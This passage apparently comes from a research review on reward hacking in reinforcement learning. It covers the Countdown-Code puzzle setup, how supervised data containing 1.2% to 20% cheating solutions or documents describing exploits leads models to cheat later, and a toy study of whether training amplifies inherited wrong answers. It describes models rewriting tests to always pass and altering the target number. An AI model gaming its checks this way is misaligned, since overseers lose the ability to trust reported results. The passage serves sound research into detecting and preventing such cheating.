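Choosing data carefully is harder than it sounds. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the tests in another, and it can edit both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier or rewrite the tests so that they always pass. The true reward is easy to compute, but training uses only the test results.

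Researchers trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with reinforcement learning, and six didn't learn to cheat. The researchers then repeated the experiment with those six, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, they had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating.

After this supervised stage, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then led several of them to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and some of the smaller models stayed below 20%.

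Fine-tuning might have changed the models in other ways, so a second experiment, which varied only the share of cheating examples in a dataset of 2,000, is better evidence about the cause. With 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B's hack rate levelled off at about 19%. With 10% and 20%, the rates for Qwen2.5-3B and its coding version reached between 45% and 52%. The form of cheating also changed. One model that had supervised training rewrote the tests, while one that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target number.

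The supervised stage trained the model by likelihood on text selected with the same flawed tests as the reward, so the text included cheating. This is a problem for every method of keeping the model close to a reference. A KL penalty measured from the fine-tuned model would discourage cheating less than one measured from the original model. Mixing more of the same text into training would further train the model to cheat.

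Descriptions of cheating can be enough for a model to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and blog posts, that described the three exploits. On their own, the documents mostly didn't make the models more inclined to cheat. But both OLMo models later learned the exploits in reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt, while both GPT-OSS models did not. Text about reward hacking is now common on the web, so a base model may well have learned about it before any tuning.

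How often a model acts on this knowledge depends on training. Suppose that a base model passes a test honestly 10% of the time and by cheating 1% of the time. Both kinds of pass earn the same reward, so the ideal tuned model keeps them in the same 10-to-1 ratio at every $\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks and the model comes to pass every time, cheating rises from 1% to about 9% of outputs.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this prediction in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to compute exactly. A tiny transformer answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the model's accepted answers.

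When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that answer's share to 2.5%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, its share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and with sampled GRPO it rose by 66 percentage points. This happened because the problems shared parameters, so when the checker accepted or rejected a wrong answer on one problem, training also raised or lowered its probability on the others. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

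Evidence from larger models is mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared leaky test suites with hardened ones in a preregistered study. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the trained models' wrong programs were ones the base model already wrote, which fits inheritance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started from two supervised mixtures and found that GRPO raised the share of hacked responses and lowered correctness, which fits amplification. Li and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the same cheat works on many problems, but nobody has tested this on a full-sized language model.

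In cases where training would have suppressed the wrong answers, their experiment found that raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the model close to the starting model, which was less honest than the one training would have produced without the penalty.
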